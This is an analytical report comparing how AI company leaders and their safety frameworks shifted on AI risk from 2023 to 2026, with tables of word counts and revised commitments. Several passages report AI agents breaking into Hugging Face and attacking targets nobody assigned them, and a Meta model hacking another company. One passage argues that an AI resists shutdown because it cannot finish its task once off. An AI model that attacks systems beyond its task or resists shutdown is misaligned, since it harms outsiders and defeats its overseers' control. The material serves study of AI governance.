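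Pichai's view of recursive self-improvement (RSI) may partly explain his calm. "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI", he said, as quoted in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*. Yet he described agents and researchers already working together in loops to build new models, and Amodei's case for pacing rests on that kind of partial automation. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sounded more excited that month, saying the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. The same article cites a report by Gladstone AI, which interviewed researchers, including some at DeepMind. Most of those interviewed expected RSI to emerge within three to twelve months.

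Hassabis wants a body that can coordinate a slowdown, Pichai worries about benefits that arrive late, and Brin is pleased that the loop has started, so calling Google moderately worried would misrepresent all three. A quotation from Google therefore needs a named speaker, and a quotation from Hassabis also needs a date because his authority to delay a model changed. He had that authority when he signed the extinction statement in 2023, as head of the laboratory that would build Gemini. By the time he backed pacing in September 2026, the decision belonged to Kavukcuoglu and Pichai.

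## Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Hassabis endorsed an extinction warning in 2023, so readers can compare his later statements with it. Meta, Microsoft and xAI had different starting points. Meta's chief AI scientist called such fears preposterous. Microsoft's chief executive did not sign the warning, though his technologists did. Elon Musk had called for a halt to the training of the largest models, which went further than the warning, and within months he was running a company that competed with the developers of those models.

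### LeCun's doubts and the case for open models

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both signed the extinction statement. He gave two technical reasons for disagreeing with them, one about language models and one about intelligence in general.

In talks in 2023, LeCun argued that a language model's errors build up because it writes its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, an answer of n tokens stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, that probability is 37% for 100 tokens and less than 1% for 500. He added that models trained on text learn little about the physical world. He estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest models of the time were trained on. He concluded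 that language models could not really plan and would not reach human-level intelligence, so fears about them were misplaced.

The formula holds only if errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Newer models check their steps and go back when they find a mistake, and agents can run their own code to see whether it works. By September 2026 OpenAI's agents were finishing research tasks of four to eight hours, though often with human help, which would be unlikely if errors only accumulated. LeCun's point about the physical world has held up better, but an AI system does not need to know how physical objects behave to break into a computer network.

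LeCun's other reason applied to any AI, however capable. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a Scientific American essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the drive to dominate evolved in social animals and is separate from intelligence, so a machine would have that drive only if someone built it in. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun sketched a system that plans its actions to satisfy goals its designers have fixed, including safety limits that learning cannot change.

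People who fear loss of control reply that a machine could resist being switched off without any urge to dominate. An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist, because it can't finish its task once it is off. LeCun wanted engineers to add limits against such behaviour. That might work in the design he proposed, but no company had yet built it. Meta and its rivals were building language models, in which developers encourage good behaviour through training and can't simply write in a fixed limit.

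Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, argued that openness makes AI safer, and his argument did not depend on these doubts. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (July 2024), he divided harm into accidental and deliberate. He considered most catastrophic scenarios accidental, and thought open models were safer against accidents because many people can examine them. For deliberate harm, he argued that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can keep criminals in check by running theirs on far more computers.

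Openness helps less against accidents than he suggested, because examining a model's weights seldom reveals what the model will do, whereas reading a program's source code often does. Openness also raises the risk of deliberate harm, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to drop its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back.

### Zuckerberg turns to superintelligence

In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg reported the first glimpses of AI systems improving themselves and wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". He wanted everyone to have a personal superintelligence, and claimed that others in the industry instead wanted AI to do all valuable work while people lived on handouts. He gave the risks two sentences, writing that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be rigorous about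 them and "careful about what we choose to open source".

Fortune (2025) read this as a caveat that Meta's AI might soon be too powerful to release openly. Meta did turn to closed models, but Griffin and Wagner describe a commercial plan in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*. Meta hired a new team, formed Meta Superintelligence Labs and prioritized models it could keep proprietary and charge for. When Zuckerberg promised in August 2026 to release some open models again, he explained that the new lab was "up and running". He did not claim to have resolved the safety concerns he had raised a year earlier, so they were probably not the main reason Meta had turned to closed models.

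LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving to found a company to build systems that learn how the physical world works. By then, Meta had centered its strategy on the kind of model he considered a dead end. After he left, Zuckerberg became Meta's main public voice on AI risk, so Meta's tone changed partly because a different person was speaking.

Zuckerberg gave his fullest account of risk on 10 August 2026 in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that the essay came days after a Meta model had hacked another company. Zuckerberg did not mention that incident, but he cited the attack on Hugging Face as a case where defenders had used open models to repair their systems.

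He now listed misuse, government tyranny and loss of human control among the risks. But he rejected the idea that enough time and research could produce one benevolent superintelligence, because people want incompatible things and no single system can serve them all. He instead proposed a balance of power in which many people and businesses direct agents that check one another. He argued that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He also argued that one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the skill, they would use it to fix their own systems.

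The lawyer example works because each side's lawyer can answer the other's in the same courtroom. Biology is less symmetrical, because an attacker needs to release a pathogen successfully only once, while defenders need vaccines, factories to make them, and months to respond. Zuckerberg called for humility on this point, since there are few precedents, and noted that criminals have long been able to make harmful compounds but rarely have. He wanted governments to control physical materials and approve new treatments faster. He also said Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples emerged, but the first example could be a catastrophic pandemic.

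He was unusually frank about recursive self-improvement. He wrote that any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to it will fall behind, and that a self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence from each gigawatt. At that rate, a system running on 1% of the world's computers would match all the others combined. His solution was for Meta and like-minded companies to build enough computing power to keep up in self-improvement while reserving the "significant majority" for people's own goals. But by his own figure, if a company gives self-improvement 10% of its computers and that part becomes 100 times as efficient, it would produce about eleven times as much intelligence as the other 90%. Reserving most of the computing power therefore protects people only if the agents that serve them also get the efficiency gains quickly.

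Zuckerberg uses "alignment" to mean that an agent shares its user's goals. He argued that billions of people won't adopt agents they don't trust, so by the time they have adopted them, alignment will have been solved. But people can trust a product for years before it fails in an unfamiliar situation, which is the kind of failure that worried Pachocki at OpenAI. Platformer objected that Zuckerberg was redefining safety as a matter of who holds power, when recent incidents had made it a practical question whether anyone can control these systems.

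This reasoning led Zuckerberg to nearly the opposite of Amodei's advice. Both men worry about what a company does with a powerful model before the public sees it. Amodei wants outsiders to inspect such models and governments to be able to stop their use. Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger is that laboratories will keep powerful models to themselves, so he wants them released. He opposed any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", and suggested giving the government unfinished versions during training so that it could repair critical systems in advance. He conceded that taking more time might be safer if American companies gained a lead of more than a few months, which is close to Amodei's theory of the lead.

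Zuckerberg also committed to having Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. This is a constraint on paper, but he controls most of the shareholder votes and so can replace the directors.

Although his emphasis had changed a great deal since the two sentences of 2025, he proposed the same remedy as in 2024, when he argued that wide access to similar models would keep bad actors in check.

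### Every laboratory for itself

Three days after Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg replied on X, without naming him, that each company could look after its own safety. His example, quoted in ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), was that Meta had held back Muse, its AI agent, for several months to work on safety and security, and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would". *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he expected other companies to do the same because people won't use agents that ignore their wishes and because companies are liable for harm that their models cause. He also supported independent evaluators, whom Meta already used in several areas.

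The delay of Muse is his best evidence, because it shows that a company can wait without an agreement. It also weakens his claim in August that even a two-month advantage is "incredibly valuable". But Meta was not leading the field, so the delay did not lose it first place and put little pressure on other companies. The market incentive covers faults that customers notice, but Hugging Face was not harmed as a customer when OpenAI's agents broke in. Although liability does cover harm to outsiders, courts act afterwards and can collect no more than a company is worth. Neither incentive does much to prevent a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

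In August he had also written that laboratories should "coordinate and adjust appropriately" if a self-improving system showed any sign of harmful behaviour. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that agents had attacked targets nobody had assigned them, and he still saw no need to coordinate. He could answer that those agents were not improving themselves. But he did not define harmful behaviour, so his condition for coordinating is as hard to apply as Altman's undefined licensing threshold.

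### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

Two Microsoft scientists, Kevin Scott and Eric Horvitz, signed the extinction statement. In an interview published two weeks later, Satya Nadella told Steven Levy of Wired that he was not at all worried about AGI arriving, or arriving fast. He was troubled by how late the Industrial Revolution had reached the part of the world where he grew up. At the Paris summit, Pichai drew a similar lesson from his own childhood in India.

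Mustafa Suleyman brought a different view to Microsoft in 2024. He had signed the extinction statement and argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that containing powerful technologies was the great problem of the age. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that Microsoft's deal with OpenAI at first limited how far he could act on this view. In November 2025, with those limits loosened, he announced his own superintelligence team.

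Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, described his team's goal as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He wanted systems suited to particular fields, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He expected a system superhuman only at diagnosing disease to be easier to control than one superhuman at everything. His example was a Microsoft system that solved 85% of the difficult cases published in a medical journal, compared with about 20% for doctors. He put avoiding harm ahead of accelerating.

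He distinguished containment, which means securing and controlling a system, from alignment, which means making it care enough about people not to harm them. He wrote that because a superintelligence would keep improving, every company and government that built one would have to do both continually, and that nobody he had met had "a reassuring answer" to how they could guarantee this. He also acknowledged that less safe systems might develop faster than safe ones, and that solving this would take coordination among companies and governments. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, quotes him as saying that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

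Suleyman's limits are unclear because he did not name an ability that Microsoft would refuse to build or a test that would make it stop. Alongside medicine and clean energy, he listed a very general product, an AI companion that would help everyone learn, act and get things done. A year later he was comparing Microsoft's base model with one of OpenAI's, and the two were roughly level. He had warned about uncontrolled AI before he joined Microsoft and kept doing so there, with the same emphasis on containment, so none of this shows that he had changed his mind.

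Nadella's emphasis shifted within a few months. In June 2026 he criticised companies that predict mass unemployment and call AI a possible weapon while asking for ever more electricity, according to Hindustan Times' *Microsoft's Satya Nadella*. He thought the public would not tolerate a few companies doing "all of the learning for the world". Zuckerberg made almost the same complaint in August. Microsoft was selling cheaper models by then, so Nadella's argument also favoured its products.

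On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, Nadella wrote on X that any AI that does not help humanity and stay under human control is "not worth pursuing". He welcomed embedded evaluators and "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right (quoted in Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). He also promised to publish, for consultation, a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models. He called for AI's benefits to spread faster and insisted that a handful of companies should not control superintelligence. He did not say who should slow down, or by how much.

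Two days later Nadella told the All-In podcast that it was a bug when agents broke into other systems, according to *微软CEO纳德拉：企业必须掌握AI主权，避免过度依赖单一大模型* (林, 2026). He said that engineers who find a fault that makes a database lose customers' records have to stop and fix it, and that an AI lab that finds a comparable fault should do the same. He wanted continuous, auditable monitoring of what agents do, and testing by outsiders.

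The comparison sets a strict standard, since a company could not justify running a faulty system on the grounds that competitors were catching up. But it assumes that engineers can find the fault and confirm the repair. Engineers can trace a database's errors to particular lines of code, and a database does not behave better when it detects a test. Pachocki described a harder problem, in which values learned in training fail in new situations and the written reasoning that would reveal the failure is becoming less reliable. Nadella himself told the podcast that AI is still an experimental science and that its builders don't fully understand how intelligence arises. In September he treated safety much more seriously than he had in his 2023 interview, but as an engineering problem, and his remarks do not show that he had come to expect catastrophe.

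### Musk, the pause letter and xAI

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover all key developers, and they called on governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. They proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit.

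Musk signed the letter, but a pause would have done him little harm. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada thirteen days earlier, and he announced it in July. A ban on going beyond GPT-4 would have stopped OpenAI from advancing while a newcomer caught up. Musk's interest in a pause does not prove he was insincere. In 2014, before OpenAI existed, he had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and he later co-founded OpenAI partly out of worry about what Google might build.

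When Elon Musk launched xAI, he argued that an AI that wanted above all to understand the universe would preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without. But curiosity is a weak safeguard, since scientists often cage the animals they are curious about.

In March 2024 Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20%, and he repeated roughly the same figure in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit. He thought a good outcome much more likely than a bad one, but he talked about the bad one when most of the industry was talking about opportunity. His belief and emphasis appear to have changed little between 2023 and 2026, though he stopped asking for a pause once he was competing to build AI himself.

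By August 2026 xAI was called SpaceXAI, and Musk told the staff of Cursor, a coding company he had bought, that people would one day be unable to control AI. He concluded that his company had to build technology to control it automatically before its rivals did, according to Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială*. He also promised to gather more computing power than any competitor. Anthropic's founders use the same reasoning to justify building AI, but Anthropic has published much more about how it would make that AI safe.

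Under the Seoul commitments, xAI had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. In February 2025 it published a draft that covered only future models, then missed its own three-month deadline for a final version. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized the omission. xAI published the report and the finished framework in August.

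The framework relied on a test called MASK to assess the risk of loss of control. MASK measures how often a model under pressure states something it does not believe. xAI would release a model if it lied in fewer than half of the cases, though someone who puts the odds of extinction at one in five would presumably want a stricter limit. The test is also weak evidence of whether a system would copy itself or resist correction, which is what people usually mean by loss of control.

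On 12 September 2026 Musk reposted Amodei's call to slow down with the comment "Dario is right". He had previously called Anthropic "misanthropic and evil". But in the summer of 2026 he admitted that he had been wrong about the company and that it led the field, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk Buries Beef With Frenemy, Calls Rival Obvious AI Leader*. By then Anthropic was also renting computing capacity from his data centres.

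Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, observes that Musk gave up nothing by posting the three words, and that he had not defended them in the days after President Trump rejected the idea. Amodei's first step, letting independent evaluators work inside the company, required no agreement with rivals and no change in the law. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would take this step, but Musk made no such promise in his post.

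## How far each company moved, by the available measures

Altman's two Senate hearings show a large change and Nadella's interviews seem to show a smaller one, but comparing six companies requires a common scale. Researchers have tried counting words, scoring essays sentence by sentence, grading companies on how openly they discuss extreme risk, and tracking every promise in a safety framework from one version to the next. None of these studies followed what all six companies said from 2023 to late 2026, so a ranking has to combine their partial results with matched pairs, meaning two statements by the same speaker in the same kind of setting at different dates.

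### Counting words at OpenAI

Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, collected 424 articles that OpenAI published on the news and research pages of its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They added 30 research publications, written wholly or partly by OpenAI staff, that used some form of the word "ethics". A program counted 75 concepts, treating variants of a word, such as "safe", "safely" and "safety", as one.

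Wilfley and colleagues were mainly interested in ethics, and found that only 16 of the 424 articles used the word in any form, 11 of them just once. The article with the most mentions announced a new compliance chief, and used the word only in the title of his previous job. Of the 180 research publications they checked, 31 used it. Wilfley and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had absorbed ethics into talk of safety, and that this was ethics-washing, the use of ethical language to protect a reputation without accepting any constraint. The counts support the claim about vocabulary better than the accusation, because a company that rarely uses the word "ethics" is an odd example of ethics-washing. An article about bias can also raise an ethical problem without using the word.

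Other rows of their table are more useful for tracking talk about risk. The last two columns below show the counts for "risk" and "governance" divided by the count for "safe".

| Year | "Safe" | "Risk" | "Governance" | "Risk" per 100 "safe" | "Governance" per 100 "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 384 | 203 | 33 | 53 | 8.6 |
| 2024 | 687 | 386 | 18 | 56 | 2.6 |
| 2025, to July | 322 | 199 | 5 | 62 | 1.6 |

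The raw counts are misleading on their own. Between 2024 and 2025 the count for "safe" falls by more than half, but the 2025 figure covers only seven months. At that pace, the full-year count would have been about 550, a drop of a fifth. The archive also grew over the decade, and Wilfley and colleagues give total mentions per year without dividing by the number of articles or words. The sixfold rise in "safe" between 2022 and 2023 could therefore mean that OpenAI discussed safety more or that it published more. Dividing one word's count by another's avoids both problems, because a longer period or a bigger archive raises both counts.

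Word counts are harder to interpret when a word's meaning changes. OpenAI's articles used "policy" 143 times in 2017, more than in any later year, because of its meaning in reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action, and not because of work with government. By 2023 the word usually appeared in phrases such as "usage policy". The use of "safe" changed as well. Many of its 121 mentions in 2019 came from Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for training agents, while by 2025 typical phrases were "safety testing" and "safety check". A rising count could therefore reflect either more product documentation or more worry.

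With those cautions, the ratios suggest that OpenAI kept discussing danger on its website but said less about who should control it. "Risk" kept pace with "safe", while "governance" fell to less than a fifth of its former share. This fits the change in Altman's requests between his two Senate hearings. But the evidence is thin, because thirty-three mentions is few enough for one or two articles to matter, and a post titled "Governance of superintelligence" appeared in 2023. "Governance" did not appear at all in 2022, so 2023 may have been the exception. There were 70 uses of "risk" per 100 of "safe" in 2022, more than in any of the three years in the table, so the rise since 2023 looks less like a trend.

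The word "risk" appeared almost twice as often on OpenAI's own site in 2024 as in 2023, an increase that anyone reading only Altman's essays would have missed. The counts are also incomplete, because the archive leaves out *The Intelligence Age*, which Altman published on his personal website in 2024. The study ends in July 2025, so it doesn't cover the company's return to warnings that November.

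### Scoring essays sentence by sentence

Counting words doesn't distinguish warnings from reassurances. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to make that distinction by reading texts closely and then quantifying his interpretations. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems. He listed 19 executives and investors with power over AI, collected 32 texts in which they discussed technology and society, and kept two texts each from the seven who had written most and most often. Altman, Amodei, Pichai and Suleyman lead AI companies, and the other three are venture capitalists.

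He labelled individual sentences in the 14 texts. A sentence earns points for the doctrine if it promises a near-utopia, treats technology as the engine of progress, plays down a concern or answers one with more technology. It earns points against the doctrine if it acknowledges a risk, contradicts one of the doctrine's beliefs or proposes a remedy that is not mainly technical. He gave the more forceful claims a weight of two and the others a weight of one, and adjusted for length by counting per thousand words. Two scores follow:

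adherence = points for − points against

balance = the smaller of the two ÷ (points for + points against)

In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that call technology the driver of progress, each with a weight of two, and four that put efficiency first, each with a weight of one. That is three and two sentences per thousand words, or 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. If dismissive answers to critics add two points, the text has ten points for the doctrine. With five points against, its adherence is 10 − 5 = 5 and its balance is 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. Balance runs from 0 for a completely one-sided text to 0.5 for an even one.

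The four company leaders came out very differently:

- **Altman** went from moderately in favour of the doctrine in July 2024, in his article on who would control AI, to extremely and one-sidedly in favour two months later in *The Intelligence Age*.
- **Amodei** wrote the text most strongly against the doctrine, his remarks on Anthropic's scaling policy at Bletchley Park in 2023. Pérez-Urbina classed *Machines of Loving Grace* as "benign" techno-optimism, which combines great hopes with arguments that progress is not automatic and that remedies need not be technical.
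- **Pichai** moved from slightly against and fairly balanced in 2020 to strongly and one-sidedly in favour in his Paris speech of 2025.
- **Suleyman** moved the other way between a chapter of his 2023 book and an article of January 2024, the only one of the seven whose adherence fell after the launch of ChatGPT.

Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. In 13 of the 14 texts, the author followed any acknowledgement of risk with a passage that managed or justified it in the doctrine's favour. In the remaining text, the investor Marc Andreessen acknowledged no risk.

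The scores are a poor measure of how far each company moved, and Pérez-Urbina himself warns that a difference between two texts may reflect audience and occasion instead of conviction. Amodei's 2023 text was a speech about a safety policy at a government safety summit, and his 2024 essay was explicitly about benefits. Pichai's 2020 text was an opinion article in favour of regulation, written before ChatGPT existed. The best example is Altman, whose score jumped within two months. His view of the danger is unlikely to have changed so much over one summer, and an article about authoritarian rivals would naturally score differently from an essay about prosperity.

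Another difficulty is that the scores measure faith in technology, which is related to risk rhetoric but not the same thing. Acknowledging a risk counts one point against the doctrine, and proposing a technical fix counts two points for it. A writer who warns that AI may escape control and asks for better monitoring tools therefore ends up one point closer to uncritical enthusiasm. Much of Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* pairs warnings with technical proposals in this way.

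The study also omits several important speakers. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing that qualified, because the rules excluded interviews, social media posts and anything under 750 words. Zuckerberg and Nadella were on the list of 19 but not among the final seven. Suleyman wrote both of his texts before he joined Microsoft. The study therefore contains nothing from Meta or xAI and, in effect, nothing from Microsoft.

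Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared two of the same texts, *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace*, and saw much less difference between them. His article appeared in 2026, but both essays date from the autumn of 2024, so it says nothing about the companies' later warnings. He argues that Altman and Amodei make the same four moves:

1. They set themselves apart from the hype about AI and then make sweeping forecasts of their own.
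2. They present advanced AI as the next step in a long human story, as if no company had chosen to build it.
3. They mention risks without letting them alter the forecast.
4. They describe a future that nobody could reach without companies like theirs, and leave out competitors, investors and revenue.

Altman's essay is about a thousand words long and concedes the risks in one sentence. Amodei's is about ten times as long and lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of physical experiments. Barkett thinks these factors make the forecasts look calculated without narrowing them, since Amodei still allows for biology to speed up anywhere from tenfold to a thousandfold. That seems a little harsh, because Amodei settles on roughly tenfold as his main forecast, and readers can dispute each of the five factors, which they can't do with Altman's single sentence.

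Pérez-Urbina weighed how much of each essay was enthusiasm and how much was doubt, and found the essays far apart, while Barkett looked at how each argument was built and found them alike. Under Barkett's method, almost any admission of risk can count as a device for making the optimism more credible, so it is hard to imagine a hopeful essay that wouldn't fit. He also compares the two people at only one moment, so he can't show that either of them changed position.

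### Grades for openness and conduct

The Future of Life Institute judged openness about extreme risk more directly, as one indicator in its regular ratings of AI companies. It collected each company's public statements, going back as far as 2014, and summarized them in a sentence or two, most recently in November 2025. It found that Anthropic's leaders regularly volunteer warnings and that OpenAI's sometimes do. Google DeepMind's leaders regularly discuss extreme risks in interviews, but corporate publications rarely mention them, and Google's own leadership does not. Meta rarely addresses them. xAI as a company publishes nothing on the subject, though Musk has long raised concerns.

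Among the six companies, the institute described a change of tone only at OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and in 2023 he called the bad outcome "lights out for all of us". In a 2025 post, *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that living through the arrival of superintelligence would feel "impressive but manageable". The institute concluded that he "appears to have tempered his warnings". It published this judgement next to OpenAI's November 2025 statement about catastrophic risk and a possible slowdown, which shows that Altman's tone and the company's were already moving in different directions.

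These summaries are informed opinion, not measurement. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter and the call for a ban on superintelligence, and it chose the quotations itself, with no fixed number per company or year. The page omits Microsoft. Some of its dates are also unreliable, which weakens comparisons of before and after. It places Hassabis's remark comparing AI with climate change in 2024, but The Guardian published it in October 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The institute's evidence also includes Altman's Senate testimony, so its verdict on him does not independently confirm that matched pair.

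The institute's full July 2026 index covers conduct as well as speech. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mainly using public documents, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Axios reported no grade for Microsoft.

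A change in rank is weak evidence that a company moved, because its rank can fall when its rivals improve. A company can also score poorly by not answering the institute's questionnaire, and xAI was one of four that did not answer it. Most relevantly, the reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached a dangerous threshold, and called this "moving the goalposts". Several reviewers, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, have warned about catastrophic risk for years, and the French developer Mistral complained that the approach penalises open models. Neither point has much to do with whether a written promise became weaker, which anyone can check by comparing the texts.

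### What happened to the written promises

Two groups of researchers compared the texts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A criterion might require the company to state how much risk it will accept, or to name the executive responsible for risk. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

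These scores give a starting level for each company but show little about change, except at xAI and Google DeepMind, which happened to revise their frameworks while the work was under way. In its draft of February 2025, xAI promised that outside teams would test its safeguards. By August it wrote only that it "may" give such teams access to fuller versions of its publications. xAI also dropped the draft's specific limits on capability from the final version. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's limits in cybersecurity tests.

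Google DeepMind's revision let the company consider how much risk a model would add beyond what competitors' models already posed. That is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if every developer reasons this way, each can cite the others' relaxed standards to justify relaxing its own.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, split each framework into individual commitments, compared each one with the next version, and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document. He also recorded new commitments. A change counted if it affected, for example, what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act or how binding it is. He then checked whether the company's own announcement of the revision would have told a reader about each change.

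Across 12 revisions by seven developers, about three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Where companies published accounts of their revisions, those accounts did not clearly identify 64% of all changes, though they mentioned the general subject of about half of these. The accounts did not clearly identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

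The table combines the levels from Stelling and colleagues with the totals from Zhu. Where Zhu traced more than one revision, the table adds up the totals for each, so a commitment that survived several revisions is counted more than once in the denominator.

| Company | Framework score, 2025 | Revisions traced | Existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Newly added | Changes not clearly announced |
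|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2 | 103 of 142 (73%) | 14 | 48 | 62% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 1 | 30 of 41 (73%) | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2 | 23 of 72 (32%) | 17 | 19 | 63% |
| xAI | 16% | 4 | 43 of 175 (25%) | 23 | 22 | No announcement |
| Microsoft | 18% | 1 | 9 of 40 (23%) | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Meta | 21% | 1 | 11 of 49 (22%) | 13 | 57 | 67% |

Anthropic and OpenAI loosened by far the largest share of their commitments, but they had also made the most. A company whose first framework was vague had little to loosen, so a small figure in the fourth column may reflect how little it first promised. Meta's low figure is better explained by its 2026 revision, which added more commitments than it changed.

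The third version of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the unconditional pause, was the largest retreat that Zhu recorded. It loosened or moved 56 of the 69 commitments in the previous version. Stelling and colleagues praised Anthropic for explaining the revision at length, and the company did explain the most important change. But it did not mention 27 of the 86 changes, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit, but it did not do so for this revision. Google DeepMind made a smaller change of the same kind. It had defined one danger level as AI that speeds up research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It then replaced that figure with "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its levels.

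Zhu does not claim that the companies were hiding anything, since the people who write an announcement may just describe what they were working on. His counts also need some caution. They group commitments that survived in another document with those that disappeared, and they treat a promise that became stricter in one way and looser in another as weakened. A Claude model classified the changes first, other Claude models checked its work, and Zhu decided disputed cases. No other person classified the changes independently. The results are unflattering to Anthropic, which makes Claude, so the choice of model probably did not bias them in its favour, but human readers might separate clear announcements from vague ones differently.

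### Who moved furthest

The ranking below is based on all of each company's shifts from 2023 to November 2026, including any it later reversed, rather than only the difference between its starting and ending positions. It counts changes in what a company asked governments to do, what it promised, and how its leaders described the danger.

| Rank | Company | Matched pair, or the nearest thing to one | What changed | Confidence |
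|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI | Altman before the Senate in 2023 and 2025 | From proposing licences to calling approval before release "disastrous", then back to binding rules in 2026 | High |
| 2 | Anthropic | The scaling policy before and after February 2026 | The promise to pause became conditional; requests to government fell from compulsory tests to disclosure and then rose to a power to block models | Moderate |
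| 3 | Microsoft | Nadella's interviews with Wired in 2023 and the All-In podcast in 2026 | From no worry about AGI to stopping work until engineers fix dangerous faults | Low to moderate |
| 4 | xAI | Musk's signature on the pause letter in 2023 and his repost of Amodei in 2026 | From an enforced halt to competing for the most computing power, then a brief endorsement of a slower pace | Low |
| 5 | Meta | Zuckerberg's essays of July 2024 and August 2026 | Loss of control joined his list of dangers; wide access remained his remedy | Low |
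| 6 | Google | Pichai at the United Nations in 2024 and in Paris in 2025 | Almost the same message about opportunity | Low |

OpenAI moved furthest however one weighs the evidence, while the other companies' ranks depend on the weighting. Its chief executive gave opposite answers to nearly the same policy question in nearly the same setting, and no other company changed direction so completely on a single request. OpenAI also used the word "governance" less on its website and weakened 30 commitments in its framework, though neither change would prove much alone.

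If only the start and end of the period were compared, OpenAI would no longer rank first, because its requests in late 2026 resembled its first ones, apart from the proposed cap on AI's abilities relative to people's. Microsoft probably would, because Nadella went from being unworried to welcoming "deliberate pacing" and did not go back. But that ranking would rely heavily on one chief executive's interviews. He was asked different questions in them, the podcast took place during an industry-wide argument about slowing down, and Suleyman had been warning about uncontrolled AI since before he joined Microsoft.

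Anthropic ranks second because it changed both its promises and its requests. Amodei has warned of catastrophe more steadily than any of his rivals, so a ranking based only on how leaders describe the danger would put Anthropic near the bottom. Someone who regards its new requests as tactical, and the conditional pause as a realistic version of the old one, could fairly place it fourth or fifth.

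The order of the last three is close to a guess. Musk signed the pause letter before he announced xAI, and the company itself never asked for a halt, so it arguably hardly moved. Zuckerberg's two essays are suited to comparison because he wrote both in the same form, but they show little change in what he wanted done.

Google is hardest to place because its leaders moved differently. Pérez-Urbina recorded a large shift for Pichai, but it began in 2020, and the study doesn't show how much of it happened after 2023. Hassabis warned throughout, and in 2026 he turned his warnings into a detailed proposal. The company also deleted its list of forbidden uses, though that list did not cover extinction or loss of control. If the deletion counted as movement, Google would rank above Meta and perhaps xAI.

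## Did the political climate drive the change?

Altman proposed licences to a Democratic chairman when Joe Biden was president, then called approval before release "disastrous" in front of a Republican chairman when Donald Trump was president. The simplest explanation is that he told each audience what it wanted to hear.

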